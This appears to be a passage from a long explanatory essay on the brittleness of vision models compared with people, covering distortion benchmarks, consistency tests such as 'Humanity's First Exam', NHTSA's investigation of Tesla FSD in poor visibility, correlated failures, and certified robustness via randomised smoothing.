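| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best model |
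|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitch | shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture in short line segments | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with up to 1,000 shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
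| Stickers | covers it with up to 1,200 patches of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best network overall, a vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%. The average person scored 47.0%, and combining the best person's score on each distortion gives 55.2%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 19.9%, so the earlier finding that people are far more robust still holds for older networks.

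The machines' lead is uneven. EVA did slightly worse than the average person on mosaics and glitches, and people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six people, while the "best model" is the best of a far larger group. That difference in group size could matter for the first three rows of the table, but it can't explain the leads of 18 to 41 points in the last three.

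### Superhuman by other means

Error consistency between models and people on these pictures ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues infer that the best models have become more robust than people without becoming more like them, and describe the models' methods as "super-human strategies". The evidence has gaps both for the models being more robust and for their working differently.

The background is the main difficulty for the first part. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object and leave hardly any of it recognisable. Some networks still named the object, probably from background that remained visible. A patch of water between the stickers makes "boat" or "fish" more likely than "chair". Li and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it.

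If this explanation is right, it supports the claim that models work differently from people but weakens the claim that they are more robust, since relying on the background is a shortcut that fails when a boat is on a trailer. The test photographs come from ImageNet, and many of the networks had an advantage because they had extra training on other ImageNet photographs, where they could learn which backgrounds go with which objects. A direct test would move the objects to unrelated backgrounds before adding the stickers, and if the networks' lead disappeared, that would show it came from the background.

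Background clues can't fully explain the best network's lead, since it also beat the best person by 35 points on the checkerboard, which hides no part of the picture completely. Part of that lead may come from the display. The students saw a picture about six centimetres wide on a monitor, where small differences inside a very dark or very bright square are hard to see. A network receives the exact pixel values and can rescale each square. In Firestone's terms, this may be a limit on people's performance. But the difference still matters to an engineer who wants to know which system copes better with a damaged image file.

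Training may also have prepared some models for these distortions. The EVA networks were trained partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which is similar to recognizing pictures despite added stickers and shapes. Li and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the networks' success.

The claim that models work differently from people is based on κ, but a large gap in accuracy severely limits how high κ can be. On the checkerboard, the best network scored 98.6% and the average person 53.1%, so κ could not exceed about 0.03 even if people also failed on every picture the network got wrong. For EVA's overall score, the limit is about 0.6.

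The study also doesn't show how much people agree with one another, because only one person saw each picture. Huber and colleagues found an average κ of 0.36 between people of different age groups on noisy pictures. If agreement is similar on these distortions, the models with the highest κ, near 0.4, make mistakes about as human-like as another person's. The evidence that models can beat people on these pictures is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the best models do so in an inhuman way.

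### Difficulty measured by people

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) addresses two of these problems. It compares models with people only at matched levels of difficulty, and it uses agreement between people as the ceiling. The human answers come from Geirhos and colleagues (2021) and cover 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with four people in each.

They first convert each accuracy *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The difficulty of a condition is then

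Δ = (mean log-odds on distorted pictures − mean on undistorted ones) / standard deviation on undistorted ones.

If people typically score 95% on undistorted pictures and 80% on distorted ones, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.39. Dividing this change by a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a Δ of about −3.1. Blur, noise and low contrast can be compared on this scale, though their own settings can't be compared directly.

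The conditions fell into four groups, from those with hardly any effect to those so severe that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues leave out the 11 of 65 conditions in which people did no better than chance, because two observers who are both guessing have no method to compare. Pooling all strengths can also distort κ upward. Suppose two observers are each right on 90% of easy pictures and 10% of hard ones, with unrelated errors within each group. On an equal mixture, κ is 0.64 only because both observers find the same pictures hard.

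Convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers did under moderate distortion, but less like people under strong distortion. Networks trained on captioned pictures, such as CLIP, matched human errors well at both levels. No network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

Some of this ranking may again come from unequal accuracy. Under strong blur and noise, κ between convolutional networks and people was close to zero, but a network that is nearly guessing can't have a high κ with people who still recognise many of the pictures. The study partly guards against this by averaging κ with how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. It covers older networks, not the models that score highest on current tests.

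In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) compared the direction of mistakes made by people and networks. An observer may, for example, mistake dogs for cats more often than cats for dogs. In the data from the 2018 experiments, people showed some imbalance in 71% of pairs of categories, and networks in 54%. But where an imbalance existed, it was more than three times as large in networks (14 percentage points against 4). Networks tended to give many different objects the same few labels. Several groups of networks with this pattern did not differ significantly from people in accuracy, so accuracy doesn't easily explain the pattern.

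### Whether human-like networks resist attacks

People ignore most adversarial perturbations, so networks that see more like people might resist them better. Hoak and colleagues tested this on 118 networks. They collected each network's scores on 106 tests from Brain-Score, a public library. Some of these tests compare networks with recordings from primate brains or with people's answers, and others measure performance on engineering tasks such as recognising low-contrast pictures. They then attacked the networks with perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, much less than the usual limit of 8/255.

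Networks' average scores for similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in their robust accuracy. Their average scores for similarity to people's answers explained 7% of the variation under the weakest attack and had no reliable relation to robustness under the stronger ones. Scores on many individual tests of human-like behaviour were negatively correlated with robustness.

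A few tests did much better, notably those that measure whether a network follows outline or surface in mixed pictures. This justifies further study but is not yet evidence that using outlines makes a network robust. Picking out the highest of 106 correlations makes them look stronger than they are. Doshi and colleagues found that adversarial training, which makes networks more robust, also makes them follow outlines more often, so a few adversarially trained networks in the sample could produce the correlation by themselves.

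### Tests that people find easy

People do far better than machines on three tests from 2026. The gap is largest on ActiveVision, which Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) present in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Its 17 tasks require looking back at the picture repeatedly, for example to follow one rope through a tangle, count separate patches of grassland or find every copy of an irregular shape. A program draws each puzzle, so the right answer is known exactly, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic scene.

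Three people answered the 85 questions, spending about half a minute on each. The models answered at their highest reasoning setting. In a second round, three of the models could also write and run their own image-processing code.

| | Without tools | With code |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | not tested |
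| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7% | not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |

The models counted too few items when there were many, and usually lost track of a path within its first one or two steps. More reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with no reasoning, the same as when it did not receive the picture. A single wrong step in a sequence made the whole answer wrong, for people as well as models. Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks because they expected models to find them hard, but they did not pick individual questions by whether models failed.

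Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected the questions in *HumanSightBench* by model failure, which is the problem described in the earlier example. They kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly, then removed those that models had largely mastered. The remaining 2,876 questions cover skills such as reading distorted text, counting and judging which way a drawn fox is looking. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models with 65.6%, ahead of Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. No model exceeded 27.5% on counting.

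The 65.6% score counts a question as solved if at least one of three attempts was right, which favors the models. A model with only a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would score about the same, since 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. But a question entered the test only if people got it right three times out of three, which puts models at a disadvantage. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

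Their results also suggest that the ActiveVision figures, which include no GPT-6 model, are going out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 37.2% of HumanSightBench and GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6%. On tracing lines, one of the skills the models lacked in ActiveVision, the score rose from 28% to 84%, though probably on only 25 questions. If the makers removed questions that earlier models could easily answer, part of the rise comes from that selection, because a new model with different weak points can answer some of the questions that remained.

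*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can combine scattered parts into a whole, such as a word hidden in the layout of a landscape. The best of 11 models, GLM-5V-Turbo, averaged 29.7% over 12 kinds of picture, GPT-5.5 scored 15.6%, and seven people averaged 66.4%. The researchers had removed pictures that people could not recognise, which favours people. The models also had to describe the picture and earned credit only if they named the hidden target. When three models answered the same 60 questions as two of the people, in the same form, the models scored between 18% and 30% and the people scored 67%, so the wording of the questions does not explain the gap.

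The best model in this test beat the human average on four of the 12 kinds, including mirrored text and animals reduced to black and white patches.

### Which of these tests measure stability

Tracing a rope and counting rings are visual skills, but failing at them reveals little about whether a model's answer would change with the light or position. A model could miscount in the same way in every version of a picture. ActiveVision and HumanSightBench each test only one version, so they can't detect a changed answer. ActiveVision could measure stability by turning each drawing into several scenes, with different materials and lighting, and counting how often the answer changes.

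GestaltBench comes closer with two of its 12 kinds of picture, which redraw photographs of animals. The models named 78% of the animals in the original photographs, 77% in the selected black and white versions, and only 14% in the versions made of typed symbols. People, tested on small samples, scored 71% on the black and white versions and 69% on the symbol versions. GPT-4o named 47% of the animals made of symbols and GPT-5.5 only 1%, which may reflect a change in how the model describes such pictures more than a reduced ability to recognize the animals.

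*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) directly measured the stability of open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families under 133 combinations of distortion and strength. How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the models lost. A mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average on one set of questions. Stretching or resampling the picture lowered it by up to 34 points, while some changes of colour and brightness that looked severe did less harm. This fits the earlier evidence on small shifts, but the paper reports no human scores for comparison.

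LAION-C includes people, but it measures average accuracy on distorted pictures, not whether one observer's answer changes between versions of the same picture. Such changes are harder to measure in people than in machines, because someone who has recognised the first version will remember it. Experimenters could show each version to a different group of people and compare the groups' answers. Running the newest models on the same versions would give the comparison these studies lack.

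## What brittleness implies for reliability

Laboratory results on altered pictures matter to users only if they reveal something about systems at work. The usual argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems in use meet nuisance changes constantly.
2. Some of those changes alter the system's answer.
3. People cannot foresee which ones will.
4. Test accuracy therefore overstates how far people can trust the system.

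### Do the changes occur in use?

Nuisance changes are common, since a camera on a moving car hardly ever takes the same picture twice. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common in driving. It is less clear whether researchers have studied the changes that systems encounter in use.

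In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defences against adversarial perturbations studied "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. In the typical game, the attacker receives a picture and may make only a small change to its pixels. Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers want the stream to stay up and will accept a different crop, a wide border or a recording filmed off a television screen. Someone wearing a mask to fool a face recogniser has no original picture to stay close to and only has to avoid suspicion.

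Gilmer and colleagues looked for cases in which an attacker needs to be stealthy. One was an advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant, but stealth was necessary there only if they assumed that someone was listening who must not become suspicious and that the device didn't confirm the command aloud. A classifier that withstands every faint perturbation may therefore be no safer against the attackers it will meet, who can crop the picture instead.

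Faint computed perturbations are even less likely to occur by accident. In the earlier linear example, a perturbation aligned with the weights had 388 times the effect of a random one of the same size, and nothing makes fog or a dirty lens align with the weights. But this objection does not apply to failures that need no attacker, such as those caused by a one-pixel shift, a change of exposure or an object lying on its side. Gilmer and colleagues confine their criticism to work that claims to improve security, and they also warn that learned systems may fail in ways that the error on held-out data does not reveal. The argument that classifiers are unreliable should therefore rest on ordinary changes.

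An ordinary change to a picture, chosen at random, can alter a model's answer but seldom does. Sideways shifts changed 6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, and a random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label on 2.4% of pictures. These figures measure how often answers change. The increase in errors is smaller, because some answers change from wrong to right.

A brittle classifier's average test accuracy is still correct if the test pictures contain the same small changes, in the same proportions, as the pictures in use, because the test already counts the resulting errors. People who trust that average can still go wrong if conditions differ from those in the test, if a task needs many right answers in a row, if many errors happen at once, or if nobody notices the errors.

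### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models get easy questions right. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. The Google team wrote 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variants that change names, the order of the text or details of the picture but require the same skill. A variant may have a different right answer. The team put each of the 544 questions to 18 models six times.

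From these results they estimated the chance that a model would be right on all 16 tries, four at each of the four questions. For each question, they calculated the chance that four tries picked at random from the six were all right. This is 1 if all six were right, 1/3 if five were, 1/15 if four were and 0 otherwise. The family's score is the product of its four chances, so one mistake in 24 tries lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

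| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models are right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but on average they pass all 16 tries in only 85.8% of families. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, the figure would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The models do much better than that because their failures are concentrated on particular questions.

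Suppose instead that a model always fails 3% of the questions and always answers the rest correctly. If the failing questions are scattered at random across the four-question families, the model passes 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the families. If they fill whole families, it passes 97%. The top five models are close to the scattered case. For Gemini 4 Carbon, one-try accuracy predicts a family pass rate of 49% if all 16 tries are independent. Its rate of getting a question right on all four tries predicts 77.4% if the four questions are independent. The measured rate is 80.5%, so its failures cluster strongly by question and only slightly by family.

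Brittleness makes a model's weak points hard to find by trying it out. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had failures on just one question, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A model that couldn't count, by contrast, would fail a whole family of counting questions. A user who sees three right answers therefore learns little about the fourth. Repeating the question doesn't help much. Giving GPT-6.2 Astra four tries, and counting the question as solved if any of them is right, raises its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Weaker models vary more from one try to the next. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost family score comes from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

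People's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to where models fail. Before the final selection, four people tried each of 315 candidate original questions. They did best on vision questions (84%) and worst on mathematical ones (76%), while the models scored 83% on the vision questions in the final set and 98% on the mathematical ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that three of them solved. This is good evidence for the premise that people cannot foresee the failures, at least by asking what they would find hard themselves.

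Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths account for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors, and a second model repeated the sorting and put the visual share at 72%. Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, so more than half of the errors would involve pictures even if the models handled text and images equally well. Stronger evidence comes from giving a model more time to reason. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased the share of mathematical families passed on all 16 tries from 55.1% to 97.5%, but the share of vision families only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

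The team kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had got it wrong, so these figures do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. They also don't show that people are more reliable. On the 136 originals in the final test, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on one try, even though the team had already removed the originals that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody has measured how often a person gets all 16 right.

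### Driving in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. FSD drives the car under the driver's supervision. It uses only cameras to detect the road, because Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. Tesla then added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor.

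The first phase ended in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In the additional crashes revealed by Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

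NHTSA then began an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must complete before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). The July 2026 letter, sent during this analysis, still describes the defect as "alleged". On 6 August, with the investigation still open, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the letter's 24 requests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

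The record shows that the crashes happened and that Tesla found it necessary to update the detection software. NHTSA's account of missing and late warnings is its interpretation of the crash data. Whether the system is legally defective is undecided. The agency suggests only that drivers "may have been unaware" that the system was impaired or that they had to step in.

We can't calculate a crash rate from nine crashes, because nobody has published how far people drove with FSD in such conditions. The agency has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather. It believes that gaps in how Tesla labelled its data may have led to under-reporting. The crashes are evidence that this kind of failure occurs on the road, but we can't tell from them whether FSD does worse in fog than a person driving alone.

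Fog also differs from the changes in most of the experiments described so far. A one-pixel shift leaves nearly all the information in the picture, whereas fog removes some of it, and people see badly in fog too. But a person usually notices that they can't see and slows down, and the alleged defect concerns the system's ability to detect poor visibility.

### Scans from a new hospital

The clearest medical example is the pneumonia classifier described earlier, which relied partly on recognising the hospital and did much worse on scans from new ones. Suppose 40% of the scans at hospital A show pneumonia, and one scan contains faint signs that triple the odds of it. The odds rise from 0.67 to 2, a probability of 67%. A new hospital marks its scans in the same way as A, but only 2% of them show pneumonia, so the same signs should give a probability of about 6%. A classifier that has learned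 to associate the markings with A's 40% rate would still give 67%.

Unlike the crash reports, this evidence comes from experiments. The experimenters had scans with known diagnoses from both old and new hospitals, so they could measure the loss of accuracy directly. It is less certain how much of the loss came from the classifier recognising the hospital, because a new hospital also has different patients and equipment. D'Amour and colleagues isolated the effect of equipment somewhat better. They trained copies of the eye disease network, and the copies' accuracy varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera. Neither result shows that a patient was harmed.

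Before relying on a classifier, a hospital can test it on its own labelled scans. With 400 scans, it can measure an accuracy near 90% to within about three percentage points. But if only 2% of its patients have pneumonia, those scans will include about eight cases, too few to estimate how often the classifier misses the disease. The hospital would have to collect extra scans from patients known to have it.

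### Why copies fail together

Two doctors with the same average accuracy will usually misread different scans, whereas copies of the same program have the same weights and so give the same answer to the same picture, apart from any deliberate randomness.

Suppose 1,000 different driving systems each fail in 1% of road conditions, independently of one another. In any one condition, about ten of them fail, and hardly ever more than 25. If the systems are identical copies, they all fail in the same 1% of conditions and none fails in the rest. The average is the same, but an insurer, a hospital or an emergency service can cope with ten failures at once far more easily than with 1,000. Real copies don't always fail together, because two cars in the same fog still take different pictures. Copies are also easier to repair, because one software update can fix them all.

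Models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions, so buying systems from several companies improves reliability less than it would if their failures were independent. In one family of four questions about spatial relations in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models, from three companies, failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three questions together accounted for only 11. Across families where at least three models failed, the hardest question drew 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question. This fits the earlier evidence that networks trained on similar pictures learn similar cues.

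### Why people struggle to supervise

A supervisor has limited attention and naturally checks the tasks that look hard. Because human and model accuracy are negatively correlated, these tend to be the tasks where the model is more accurate. For example, a supervisor might check a model's logical deductions and trust its counting, even though the counting is more likely to be wrong.

The errors are also rare and often plausible. GPT-6.2 Astra gets about one in 45 of these questions wrong, even though they were chosen to be hard for models. When any of the 18 models failed a question, its answer was off by one or wrong in a single element 40% of the time. Someone who reads "14 keys" under a picture of 15 has no reason to doubt the number unless they count the keys.

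Having a person answer the same questions independently helps catch a model's errors, because people and models tend to err on different questions. If a person is wrong on 9.2% of questions and a model on 2.2%, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 0.2%. But the person has to do the whole task before seeing the model's answers, and someone has to settle the 11% of cases in which exactly one of them is wrong, so the model saves much less labour than intended.

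A warning one second before impact comes too late, because a driver takes one and a half seconds to react, and at 30 metres per second the car covers 45 metres in that time. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed Tesla's alert for poor visibility from red to yellow and removed its chime. In its letter, the agency asks what studies led to that decision and whether public statements match the system's abilities. One of those statements is a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes that has little reason to watch more closely in fog.

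### What can be guaranteed

Nobody can promise that a classifier will be right on every picture, but it is possible to prove that its answer stays the same within a stated pixel distance. Randomised smoothing does this for any classifier *f*, however complicated. The user adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, runs *f* on each and takes the most common label. If *f* returns that label with probability *p*, where *p* is more than one half, the most common label cannot change under any perturbation with a Euclidean norm smaller than

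*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used for the distance to a flat boundary, with an error rate of 1 − *p*. A flat boundary is the worst case here, so the guarantee holds for boundaries of any shape.

The radius is small. On a picture with 150,528 values, a perturbation with a norm of 1.16, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.003, which is less than one step on the scale of 0 to 255. Dimming the picture by 20% moves it by 38.8, which is 33 times as far. More computation helps only a little. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99993, which raises the radius to 1.9. More noise increases the radius in proportion, but covering a distance of 38.8 with *p* = 0.99 would require a standard deviation of almost 17 on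 pixel values that run only from 0 to 1. Even noise of 0.5 is severe, so *f* has to be trained on very noisy pictures and loses accuracy.

The guarantee is more useful for one specific change than these figures suggest. Dimming, for example, moves a picture along a straight line. Seventeen points spaced evenly along a line of length 38.8 are less than 2.33 apart, so a radius of 1.163 around each covers the whole line. If the smoothed classifier gives the same label at all 17 points, each time with *p* of at least 0.99, its answer provably stays the same at every brightness in between. The guarantee does not cover other pictures at the same distance, many of which show something else. Checking combinations of changes also takes much more computation, since six kinds of change with 17 settings each make more than 24 million points.

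A proof of robustness shows only that a classifier's answer stays the same when the input changes within a set limit. That answer can be wrong from the start, or become wrong because the change altered the content, as happened with the provably robust digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

### Variants, abstaining and a second sensor

Testing a model on several versions of each picture finds failures that one test picture per object would miss, and some of this testing needs no labels. If a model answers a yes-or-no question differently for two versions of a picture that have the same right answer, one of its answers must be wrong. If its answers differ on 6% of such pairs, its average error over both versions is at least 3%. When the two answers agree, both may still be wrong.

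A system can also compare its answers to several variants of an input while it is in use. Among pictures where at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer, about a third of the shifts changed it. Five random shifts of such a picture would produce conflicting answers about 86% of the time, and the system could treat the conflict as a warning. This check takes five times the computation. It also covers only the changes an engineer thought to include, which is why NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test its detection software.

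Abstaining means declining to answer when an error seems likely. Vision-language models rarely do this on their own. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the models avoided a definite answer in only 4% of their failures. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not count how often the models hedge when they are right, so a user can't tell how well doubt predicts an error.

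A separate detector can determine when a classifier should abstain, as Tesla's software is supposed to do, but the detector is itself a classifier, with the labels "clear" and "degraded". It can be brittle too, and when degraded conditions are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose the view is degraded for one minute in 1,000, and the detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the clear ones. In 100,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Drivers will learn to ignore it, and engineers will be tempted to make it less sensitive, which makes it miss more of the degraded minutes. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether its efforts to reduce false detections had this effect. Abstaining also requires a fallback. A hospital can send a doubtful scan to a radiologist, but a car on a motorway has to keep driving until its driver responds or it can stop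 safely.

A second sensor can supply information that the camera has lost. Radar measures reflected radio waves, so it still works when sunlight blinds the camera. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 0.01%. But if some condition makes both miss 0.1% of obstacles, the combined rate can't fall below 0.1%, ten times the rate for unrelated misses. A second camera behind the same windscreen shares far more causes of failure with the first than a radar does. The designers also have to decide what the car should do when the sensors disagree, because a system that brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle will also brake for the false alarms of both.

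It is unknown how much radar would have helped in the nine crashes. One of the documents Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of relying on cameras alone, and has asked for the tests and internal messages behind it. Until those are public, the title is weak evidence about the crashes.
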